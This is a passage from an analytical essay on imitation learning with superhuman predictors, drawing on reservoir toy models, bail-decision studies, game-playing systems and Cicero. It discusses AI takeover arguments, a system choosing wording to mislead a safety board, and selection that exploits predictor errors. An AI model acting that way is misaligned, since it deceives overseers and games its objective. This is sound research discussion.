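One remedy is to let operators work with the predictor and train the policy to imitate those records instead. For common forecasts, a few records are enough to tell a poor imitation from a good one. Suppose a policy nearly always follows the forecast, choosing the high release 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its average log loss against the invented informed operators would be about 3.9 nats per record, compared with 0.9 for a policy that weighs forecasts as they do. Ten records would, on average, favour the second policy by a factor of about ten trillion.

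Rare forecasts are harder to cover. Suppose one storm in 10,000 brings a warning that the dam may fail. Christiano's scheme of consulting a human on a random 0.001% of decisions would take a billion storms, on average, to catch one such case. The records also go out of date. Operators who worked with an unreliable early version of the predictor were right to doubt it, but a policy that copies them will still give its forecasts too little weight after it has improved.

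The other remedy is to have the policy ask a person whenever its input is unfamiliar. This directs human attention to cases with few records, but the policy has to detect which inputs are unfamiliar. A 20% flood risk looks the same in the forecast field whether it comes from heavy rain or from a crack in the dam that no operator has heard about, so a policy that receives only the number has no reason to ask. The person it consults may also be meeting this kind of forecast for the first time. Developers can combine this remedy with imitating advised operators, which provides practised answers to familiar forecasts, but nobody will have practice with a forecast that people have never seen.

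### Mistakes that compound

Imitation has another weakness only when a policy acts many times in a row. Suppose the policy departs from good practice in one of every hundred logged situations. If it releases too little water, the reservoir ends up higher than the operators would have left it, and the logs contain fewer examples of what to do at that height. The next release is then more likely to be wrong too.

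Over a season of 100 daily decisions, a policy that recovers from every mistake at once makes one mistake on average. If its first mistake leads to a situation so unfamiliar that it never recovers, the average is about 37. Without recovery, a 50-day season would average about 11 mistakes, so doubling the season's length more than triples the number of mistakes. A real system would fall somewhere between full recovery and none.

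Forecasts could help here, because a good predictor is still accurate at an unusual water level, and a rising flood risk is a sign that something needs correcting. But the policy needs to respond to a higher predicted risk by releasing more water, and it did not learn to do that from the old logs.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) mentions a known remedy, the DAgger algorithm. The machine acts, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the machine reaches, including those it reached by mistake. DAgger's advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the machine gets better at predicting the expert, because there are fewer mistakes to compound. The paper itself is about a different error, which does not shrink as the machine's predictions improve.

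### When the demonstrator knew something else

The error arises when demonstrators acted on information that the imitator doesn't have. In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A machine that observes many experts, without access to what they knew, learns that they open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the machine has to choose, it opens a box at random. It treats this guess as an expert's informed choice, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is 50%.

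A longer example uses five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds in which the imitator counted its own past choices as evidence. In two of the three runs, it settled on a bad machine. In one of those two, it pulled machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times.

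Three runs are only an illustration, but arithmetic explains the pattern. An expert pulls machine 3 six times as often when it is the best as when it isn't, so an imitator that mistakes its own pull for an expert's multiplies the odds that machine 3 is best by six. A losing pull should divide those odds by three. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after every losing pull.

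Treating the imitator's own actions as interventions, like the "do" in the hypothetical bank announcements, fixes this problem. An intervention is evidence about what follows it, but not about what came before. In all three runs that used this rule, the imitator explored more and came to favour the best machine.

At the reservoir, the hidden information might be a phone call. Suppose the dam upstream called to warn the operators of a surge in 5% of storms, the operators made high releases in those storms and no others, and nobody logged the calls. An imitator that makes high releases in a random 5% of storms matches the logged frequencies exactly, so its KL divergence from the record is zero, but it misses 95% of the surges.

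Some hidden facts, such as an operator's temperament, are harmless. If some operators are bold and others cautious, an imitator that begins boldly can reasonably infer that it is copying a bold operator and keep acting boldly. Temperament affects only the operator's actions, so this inference can't produce a false belief about the river.

More demonstrations don't help with facts about the world, however large the model. Once the imitator makes a different choice from the demonstrator, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the imitator's choice may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem. Their working method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can say, after each choice the imitator makes, what they would do next.

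A predictor can close part of this gap. If it forecasts the surge, the policy gets from the forecast what the operator learned by phone, and the error shrinks or disappears. But a new gap may open when operators who see the forecasts overrule one because of something that neither the predictor nor the log contains. A policy given the forecast but not the operator's reason learns how often to overrule forecasts but not which ones to overrule.

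### What people do with machine advice

Researchers have measured fairly thoroughly how well people use advice from machines. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations.

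People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The second result depended heavily on which of the two was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems.

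Two tasks from one group of experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the machine. If they are right, the losses should grow as predictors improve.

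When the AI is more accurate than people, they could improve their results by always following it, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should take part at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. In a two-part system, the reason is that somebody still has to weigh the flood risk against the farmers' need for water in August. A measure that scores only forecast accuracy would count an operator who knowingly accepted a small flood risk for the farmers' sake as failing to use the advice.

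Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this was because most participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes.

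When people received both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = +0.30), though the credible interval included zero (−0.18 to +0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the few that provided it may have differed in other ways. In three studies with data on each trial, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had useful signals to learn from.

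This affects whom the policy should imitate. An operator in the first week with a new predictor is much like the participants who got no feedback. Experience would help, but floods are rare. An operator who faces four big storms a year and always makes the medium release, with its 8% risk, would see about one flood every three years. Learning from those floods whether 8% was accurate would take a long career.

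### Judges with risk scores

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested machine advice on real decisions. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses criminal history and age to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Kosuke Imai and co-authors first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later used interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge received the assessment in a random half of those cases.

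The table shows how often the decision agreed with the recommendation, calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| Recommendation | Agreement when the judge did not see it | Agreement when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on signature | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 70% (659 of 943) | 76% (716 of 948) |

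Decisions matched the recommendation in three cases out of four, but most of that agreement would have occurred without it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the agreement rate alone overstates deference. The test for a leak compares actions with and without forecasts for the same reason.

The advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. By that measure, the human was better than the algorithm. The meta-analysis found that combinations do best in this situation, yet the advice still had no detectable benefit. A trial in one county with a simple scoring formula can't settle how people would treat a superhuman predictor, but it casts doubt on the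 idea that people defer to a machine merely because they are shown its advice.

Other evidence from courts supports this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk scores and judges, finds that the scores have modest effects and that judges often override them, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. When Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing, their influence fell over time. In one laboratory study, participants who saw a machine's forecast of reoffending changed their own in only 7% of cases. In another, participants given an algorithm's advice forecast more accurately than those without it, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

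Some overrides reflect real knowledge. The review describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The better judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. A policy trained on all of these overrides, without the details of each case, would learn a blend of good judgement, poor judgement and possible bias.

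### Copying the advised person exactly

An exact imitation of an advised person includes that person's lapses. Suppose a broken sensor leads the predictor to report a 1% flood risk for a low release when the true risk is 20%. An operator who has stopped checking the sensors makes the low release, and so does a faithful imitation. Another operator dismisses a correct 20% warning after ten dry years, and the imitation dismisses such warnings as often as the operator does. Neither lapse is a leak, because the imitated operator has the same lapse. A policy that checked the sensor every time would have a higher divergence from these operators than one that copied their neglect.

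Imitating a group can also produce behaviour unlike that of any member. Suppose half the advised operators ignore the forecasts and the other half always make the high release. An imitator that chooses independently for each storm makes the high release about 53% of the time, which matches the group's average, so it makes about five in ten storms. An operator who obeys the forecasts would make ten, and one who ignores them would make four or more in only about one in a thousand such seasons. The imitator's record over the season therefore resembles no operator's, unless its training also scores whether its choices are consistent with one another.

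Models trained to imitate people don't copy them exactly, and some of the differences are improvements. *Man and machine* cites a study in which a model trained to predict judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) identifies five ways this can happen. An imitator can average out individual mistakes, as in the Maia chess models, answer each question as the relevant specialist would, combine what different people know, extrapolate better from the same observations, or use knowledge that people apply but can't state.

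At the reservoir, such a policy might combine a dam engineer's understanding of what 20% means with a farmer's knowledge of what water is worth in August, and could then respond to a forecast more sensibly than either of them. When Cunningham wrote, he found little clear evidence of superhuman performance beyond the gains from averaging and from pooling expertise. But even those gains make "it only imitates people" a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the policy could respond in ways that nobody has seen an operator respond, even if those responses are good.

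### Would a good imitator do what no human has done?

The strongest case for imitation concerns much larger harms than floods. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator towards being hard to distinguish from one. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation should explain carefully how training would fail.

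David Krueger had offered a short account of that kind in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions come from a process that involves planning, so a flexible model that learns to reproduce them should learn a similar process, though probably not exactly the same one. A person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model infers a planner without those limits. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters and allowed that the mistakes might be harmless. He also noted that a human may base a decision on context that the model can't see, a difficulty that Ortega and colleagues later analysed.

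Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like the behaviour of a planner that first seizes the world's resources to ensure success. A model that confused the two would predict the training data badly. If a small change would turn the wrong planner into the right one, training should make that change. This reply is convincing for the end of a long training run on data that exposes the difference, but less convincing for earlier stages, since a network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning.

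Forecasts weaken the reply in another way. Without a predictor, a policy that planned better than people would have to learn how the world works. With forecasts in its input, it needs only a very short rule, "take the action with the best forecast." This rule doesn't reduce the policy's accuracy on logs with no forecasts, as the obeying policy at the reservoir shows. Records of operators who were given forecasts would quickly rule it out, but only for the kinds of forecast in those records.

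Krueger's example of the planning horizon is a harder case. Suppose operators plan a week ahead because weather forecasts are of little use beyond that. One policy that fits their logs plans for a week, and another plans as far ahead as its forecasts allow. If both policies get a predictor that is accurate for a year, they will behave very differently. We can't tell from the logs which policy imitates the operators better, because the logs don't show whether the operators didn't care about next spring or just couldn't foresee it.

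Cohen and Hutter's main argument runs into the same ambiguity. In an online discussion of their paper, a commenter pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can infer little about who would be willing. The commenter still thought imitators were likely to be safe because they wouldn't be very powerful. An opponent answered that people usually gain power gradually and few want it without limit, so a good imitator would stop early too. They disagreed, with no data on either side, about how many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. The commenter would have been surprised by a figure below 10%, while the opponent thought very few people would take it.

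A superhuman predictor changes what the policy can do but not its motives. Cohen and Hutter rely on human inability in one place, where they argue that a model continuing a story about a machine taking over the world won't include a plan that works, because human authors don't know one. That argument would no longer hold if the author could use a predictor to estimate how likely each plan was to succeed. Their other premise, that very few people would accept extinction, doesn't depend on human ignorance, so the predictor doesn't undermine it.

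Cohen and Hutter also address the worry that an imitator of planners must contain a planning routine, which might pursue ends of its own. Such a routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. They point out that an imitator runs the routine only to work out what a human would do, so nothing carries out the resulting plan in the world. In the advice setup, the actions are releases from a real dam and the predictor supplies an excellent account of their effects, so of the three inputs, only the humanlike goal still comes from imitation.

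Smaller abuses are more likely than a takeover, and the imitation argument is less informative about them. Suppose the predictor assigns a 97% probability to the safety board approving a higher water level if the request is worded one way, and 40% if it is worded plainly. No operator in the logs had that information. Many honest people would use the more persuasive wording, and some would use it even if it misled the board. A policy that did the same would be imitating informed people correctly, and it would pass the test for a leak. To find out how many people would mislead the board, someone has to give people forecasts of this kind and record what they do, preferably in a setting where misleading the board can't cause a flood.

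## Can forecasts choose among humanlike actions and keep them humanlike?

A policy trained without forecasts may respond badly when given them. Selection avoids this problem because the policy doesn't receive the forecasts. The developers write a rule that uses the forecasts to rank the policy's proposals, so they also decide how much the forecasts count.

### The best trade between value and likeness

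Let U(a) be the value of action a, calculated from the forecasts. The developers want a high average value and a low divergence from the human policy, so they choose the policy π that maximises

λ × E_π[U] − D_KL(π ‖ π_H).

Here E_π[U] is the average of U over the system's choices, and λ is the number of nats of divergence that one unit of value is worth. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_H(a) × exp(λU(a)) / Z,

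where Z is the sum of π_H(a) × exp(λU(a)) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Put simply, the system takes the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value, and rescales.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives λU(a) = ln π*(a) − ln π_H(a) + ln Z. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximised turns it into

ln Z − D_KL(π ‖ π*).

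The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. Therefore, no policy with the same divergence from π_H as π* has a higher average value.

In the reservoir example, let U be 1 minus the flood risk, which is 0.80 for a low release, 0.92 for a medium one and 0.99 for a high one. With λ = 10, the weight of the medium release rises by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, relative to the low release, and that of the high release rises by e^1.9, or about 6.7. Multiplying the human probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 by these relative factors gives weights of 0.60, 1.16 and 0.33. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 29%, 55% and 16%.

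| λ | Low / medium / high | Flood risk | KL from logged operators | KL from informed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 35 / 5% | 14.9% | 0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 29 / 55 / 16% | 10.3% | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 9 / 58 / 33% | 6.7% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.1 / 17 / 82% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The 10% veto reduced the flood risk to 7.1% and produced a divergence of 0.92 nats. With λ = 20, the formula gave a lower risk and a smaller divergence, because it makes low releases rarer without forbidding them.

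At λ = 10, the system behaves almost exactly like the informed operators. Both sets of numbers are invented, so the match isn't evidence of anything, but it does suggest that developers should fit λ to the choices of people who had the forecasts. If they keep raising λ as long as doing so reduces flooding, the system will go further to prevent floods than an informed operator would.

At λ = 50, the system makes the high release before 82% of storms. U leaves out the farmers' August water, so only the operators' habit of rarely making high releases protects it, and a large λ overrides that habit. Developers could subtract a penalty for lost water from U, but they would have to do the same for everything else operators consider, including things nobody has written down.

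### Taking the best of several proposals

The formula needs a probability for every possible action. That is easy with three releases but impractical when an action is a paragraph of text or a robot's movement. Best-of-n sampling, which the reservoir example used with two and ten proposals, only requires sampling n proposals and carrying out the one with the highest U.

The divergence of this procedure from the human policy is at most

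ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.19 nats for two proposals, 1.40 for ten and 1.84 for 16. To see why, rank all actions by U and let u be the share of human proposals that a given action beats. For a single proposal, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and since ln u averages −1/n for the winner, this comes to ln n − (n − 1)/n.

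The bound is exact when no two actions tie. Ties reduce the divergence, so ten proposals at the reservoir produce a divergence of 1.12 nats rather than 1.40. This is close to the best possible trade-off, since the exponential formula would reach the same 5.3% flood risk at 1.09 nats.

Best-of-n also offers some safety, because the system can't take any action more than n times as often as people do. An action that people take with probability p appears among n proposals with probability at most n × p. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring share of human actions, have a similar cap. With the exponential formula, the cap depends on λ and on how widely U varies. None of these caps guarantees good behaviour, and a limit on KL divergence can provably fail.

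### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tested this kind of selection in 2021 on games with millions of recorded human moves. In chess they used the Maia models, which also estimate who will win. Their Go model learned from about 73,000 professional games. In both games, the estimates of who would win came from a network trained on human play, so the predictor wasn't superhuman.

They combined the two outputs with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible future positions. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest

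Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (N(a) + 1).

Q(a) is the average result the search has found for move a, and τ(a) is the human model's probability of that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. A move that people rarely make needs a high Q before the search spends much time on it, and a larger c strengthens this effect. After 50 simulated lines of play, the system chooses each move in proportion to how often the search tried it. Other researchers had shown that the resulting policy approximates a KL-penalised optimum, although with the two policies in the opposite order in the KL term.

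Jacob and colleagues measured how humanlike the system was by *top-1 accuracy*, the share of positions in which its most likely move was the one the person made. They measured strength by having the system play 1,000 games against the human model, which played without search, and counted a draw as half a win. The chess figures are for the Maia model of players rated about 1900.

| Weight on human model (c) | Chess: moves matched | Chess: wins | Go: moves matched | Go: wins |
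|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c gives the search more influence. Down to c = 2, this makes the system both stronger and, by this measure, more like the people it models. Below 2, the system keeps getting stronger but becomes less like them.

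The gain from search varies in a way that fits the explanation that people look ahead too. Search improved the matching of players rated 1100 by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for those rated 1900. For the 1900 players, the gain was about 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 points in the slowest games, where they had more time to think. The margin of error for the slower games is wide because there were few of them.

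The wins are less impressive than they look because the opponent was the raw Maia model, which plays hundreds of rating points below the people it copies. Nobody tested the combined system against those people. Jacob and colleagues reasonably conclude that search would bring the model closer to human strength. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the forecasts are far better than the people's own, but a separate test of KataGo, a Go program that trains without human games, gives an idea of how far skilled play departs from human play when nothing keeps it humanlike. Its three versions, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves.

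### Games with partners and rivals

Hanabi is a cooperative card game, with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games, estimated the final score after each legal move by simulation, and applied the exponential formula directly. Their λ multiplies the divergence rather than the value, so it is the inverse of the λ used above. I'll call it the penalty.

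| Penalty | Human moves matched | Average score of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 5 | – | 18.7 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| None | 25.3% | 20.2 |

With a penalty of 10, the search matched people at least as well as imitation alone and raised the score to 15.2. Reducing the penalty to 2 lowered the match rate by about one percentage point and raised the score by another six points. Removing the penalty made play far less human and lowered the score.

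In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They submit their orders at the same time and can rarely win without help from others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer from each other's moves who is cooperating. Jacob and colleagues sampled up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from an imitation policy. A network trained on human games estimated the value of the resulting positions, and the search looked for a policy for each player that balanced this value against the KL penalty.

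In games with six copies of the imitation policy, an equally good seventh player would score 14.3% on average. With a penalty of 0.1, the search scored 21.1% and matched human orders about as often as the imitation policy did. With a penalty of 0.001, it scored 52.7% and matched human orders about 6% more often than search without a penalty, which scored about 46%. At best, then, the search matched people about as often as imitation did, whereas in chess and Go it matched them more often. Two agents trained mainly through self-play matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

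*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from choosing single moves to training an agent, Diplodocus. The agent learned through self-play in which every player was penalised for departing from human behaviour. The size of the penalty varied, to prepare the agent for players ranging from close imitators of people to much more calculating ones.

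Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the machine. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent trained without human data averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. A third kind of agent, trained to play the best response to a pure imitation of people, averaged 23%. The standard errors are about 4 points, and the researchers accept that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than the best-response agent.

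The tournament is weaker evidence that selection keeps actions humanlike. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own orders with a penalty of only 0.0001, equivalent to λ = 10,000 in the reservoir formula. At that setting, the human probabilities hardly affect the choice among the 30 or so proposals. The good matching score also doesn't describe the orders Diplodocus played, because Bakhtin and colleagues measured how well the trained network matched people before the search. The human data clearly gave Diplodocus a good model of the other players. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two versions, which suggests that its play was at least easy for people to work with.

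### Using a superhuman engine to predict people

Humanlike chess programs have continued to improve in the several years since those experiments. The latest Maia model, Maia-3 from *Chessformer* (2026), takes both players' ratings as input. Its predictions are less reliable for the very best players, perhaps because those players calculate more.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) contrasts two ways to add that calculation. Allie, a 2025 program, runs a tree search on models that learned from human games. It also predicts how long a person would think about the position and searches longer when that time is longer. Matilda separates imitation from calculation. A frozen copy of Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves. Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine, scores them, and a small third network adjusts their probabilities.

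The exponential formula adds λU(a), plus a constant, to the logarithm of each probability. Matilda instead learns its adjustment by training on moves that people made. It can give an engine score a large weight in one position and none in another. The adjustment is zero before training, so the system starts as an exact copy of Maia-3. Matilda chooses among only 16 moves, but even for players rated above 3000, these included the human's move in 99.7% of decisions.

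For those players in blitz games, top-1 accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Average log loss, which also reflects the probabilities given to lower-ranked moves, fell by 18.5%. To isolate the engine's contribution, Carlson trained pairs of smaller models that differed only in whether they received the engine's scores. The scores reduced the loss by 2.3% for players in the 2800s, 5.1% in the 2900s and 9.6% above 3000. A different engine, Lc0, gave similar results except above 3000, where it helped somewhat less. The benefit was largest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the human avoided it.

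For players rated between 2500 and 2800, Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1%. This is weak evidence about the value of engine scores, because most of the blitz positions in that range had none. A repeat of the experiment in Go provides better evidence. Search scores improved the prediction of professionals' moves by about 2% but made almost no difference for strong amateurs, even though the amateur models had at least five times as much training data.

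So strong amateurs don't choose moves as if they knew the results of a superhuman search. If developers fitted λ to these players' moves, it would be near zero, and the predictor would have almost no influence. It would be larger for the best professionals, because their own calculations agree more often with the engine's. In both cases, λ would reflect how people choose without the forecasts, as it would if the reservoir developers fitted it to the old logs.

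Carlson also found that the records of elite play were largely not human. In the raw data for players rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of decisions came from accounts that Lichess, the chess site that supplied the games, had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed those decisions. A policy trained on the raw data would have learned to imitate engines, and its matching score on similar data would have looked excellent. The same problem could arise in any activity where people already use machines, usually without labels to identify the machines' decisions.

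### Robots

Mistakes also compound when a robot clones human demonstrations. *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) uses a predictor to limit this. The system has a policy that copies the demonstrator, a world model that predicts the next state after each action, and a third network that measures how unfamiliar a state is. The third network learns to remove noise from states in the demonstrations, so a large error suggests that the robot is in a state unlike those in the demonstrations.

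The robot plans a short series of actions that the world model expects to end in a familiar state, then adds a fraction of the first planned action to the cloned one:

action = cloned action + 0.2 × planned correction.

If the expected unfamiliarity passes a threshold, the robot stops or, during training, requests another demonstration. This method performed better than the cloned policy alone in tasks such as stacking cubes and fitting a nut onto a peg.

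SAFARI uses forecasts to keep the robot near human behaviour, while the reservoir system uses them to get a better outcome. The factor of 0.2 matters because a robot that chose actions only for their familiarity could hover forever over a spot that appears in every demonstration, without ever succeeding at its task.

Adding a correction also differs from choosing among proposals. If the cloned policy steers left around a glass and the correction points right, their sum may go straight into it. A system that instead sampled several movements from the cloned policy and ranked them with the world model would carry out one of them as proposed. But it can't do anything useful if all the proposals are bad. Ranking also relies more on the world model, because an error about a single movement can decide which one the robot makes.

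### Why the best forecast is often too good

Suppose the policy proposes 16 release schedules that all carry a true flood risk of 8%. The predictor's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each forecast is right on average, but the system picks the lowest of the 16, which is typically about 1.8 standard deviations below the truth. The system therefore acts on a forecast of about 2.7% when the true risk is 8%.

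With two proposals, the average error of the chosen forecast would be about 0.6 standard deviations, and with 100 it would be 2.5. Sampling more proposals therefore makes the system look safer even when the real risk doesn't change. This can happen without any departure from human behaviour, since all 16 schedules could be ones that operators use every week.

The exponential formula is less vulnerable to the predictor's errors. When it is used to choose among many equally likely and equally good options, the forecast for the chosen one is too favorable by about λ times the variance of the errors. With λ = 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, that is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for picking the lowest of 16 forecasts. The KL penalty therefore also limits the effect of the predictor's errors, to the extent that people's habits don't reflect the same errors.

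A predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly wouldn't have this fault. The posterior already accounts for how little the data show about each option, and choosing the lowest forecast provides no new information about the river. But trained networks only approximate the posterior, and selection favors the options whose forecasts are too optimistic.

Those are often the options that people rarely take, because the predictor has the fewest records of them. Imagine that the logs contain 16 unusual gate settings, each used ten times and each with a true flood risk of 20%. Each setting has about an 11% chance of having no recorded floods, and the chance that at least one of the 16 has none is 84%. A predictor that relied only on these counts would forecast zero risk for a setting with no recorded floods, and a system choosing the highest value would prefer that setting to the high release,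 whose true risk is 1%.

Experiments with Hanabi provide some evidence of this. Estimating the score after each move requires estimating the hidden cards, and Jacob and colleagues did this with a network trained on games between copies of the imitation policy. When one player searched and its partner only imitated people, the average score was 21.2 with a small penalty and 20.6 with none. They suggest that the card estimates got worse as the search moved away from the kind of play used to train the network. In a version where players always took their top choice, search without a penalty scored 22.8 with the network's estimates and 23.5 with exact probabilities, so the errors measurably lowered the score.

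When both players searched, dropping the penalty led to a larger loss, nearly three points. Each player searched on the assumption that the other would play like the imitation policy, which was roughly true only while the penalty kept them both close to that policy. At the reservoir, a predictor that learned how farmers and the upstream dam respond to ordinary releases would face a similar problem if the system began making releases they had never encountered.

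### What a move-by-move score misses

The Hanabi imitation policy's most likely move matched the human move 63.6% of the time. Two copies of the policy averaged 8.8 points when they sampled moves from the learned probabilities and 19.7 when they always played the most likely move. The people in the training games averaged 15.9. The 63.6% accuracy is the same for both ways of choosing moves because it depends only on the most likely move, so it doesn't determine whether the copies score above or below people.

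Log loss would distinguish the two, but it scores each move separately. A few mistakes can end a Hanabi game with no points but have little effect on an average over millions of moves. The test positions also come from human games, so they don't show how the system behaves in positions that only its own earlier choices would produce.

Small differences also add up. At λ = 10, the reservoir system diverges from the logged operators by 0.23 nats per storm, or about 4.6 nats over 20 comparable storms. An observer who knew both policies would then typically have odds of about 100 to 1 that the releases didn't come from those operators. In chess, adding a player's identity to Matilda reduced its average loss by only 0.4%, yet *Chessformer* cites earlier research that reliably identified individual players from just a few of their games. A difference that barely changes the average score per move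 can therefore be obvious over many moves.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, is the best example of a system that people could watch over whole games. It plays the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in ordinary English. A planner chooses its moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human participants' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

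In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether Cicero also negotiated like a person. Cicero won nearly all of two dozen games with humans, but its opponents could reliably tell which player it was. The researchers counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then didn't order it, and a message as persuasive if the recipient's plan changed to the move it suggested. By these measures and by the players' own labels of lies, Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. It was also more transactional with other players, whereas top human players build alliances.

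Conversation may have contributed little to Cicero's wins. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages and the other four couldn't. The most useful form of messaging added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, compared with sending random messages from old games, and the true difference could easily be zero. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. These games don't measure how much messages matter with human partners, but they suggest that the planner accounted for most of Cicero's success. Richelieu and DipLLM, two later systems listed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), also aimed at stronger play.

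Some of Cicero's differences from people are welcome. Few developers would want to add lies to make a system negotiate more like a person, and a reservoir manager might prefer a machine that never makes farmers promises it intends to break. But nobody chose this difference in honesty by setting a penalty. Players noticed it only after hours of dealing with Cicero, and a table of matched moves wouldn't have shown whether the system was more or less honest than people.

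## How well does a limit on departure from human behaviour hold?

Developers would rather limit in advance how far a system can depart from human behaviour than learn how it departs by watching it, as players did with Cicero. Such a limit can also cover actions nobody has thought to test. The simplest comes from the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks human actions by predicted value, keeps the best fraction q of them, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to how often people take each action.

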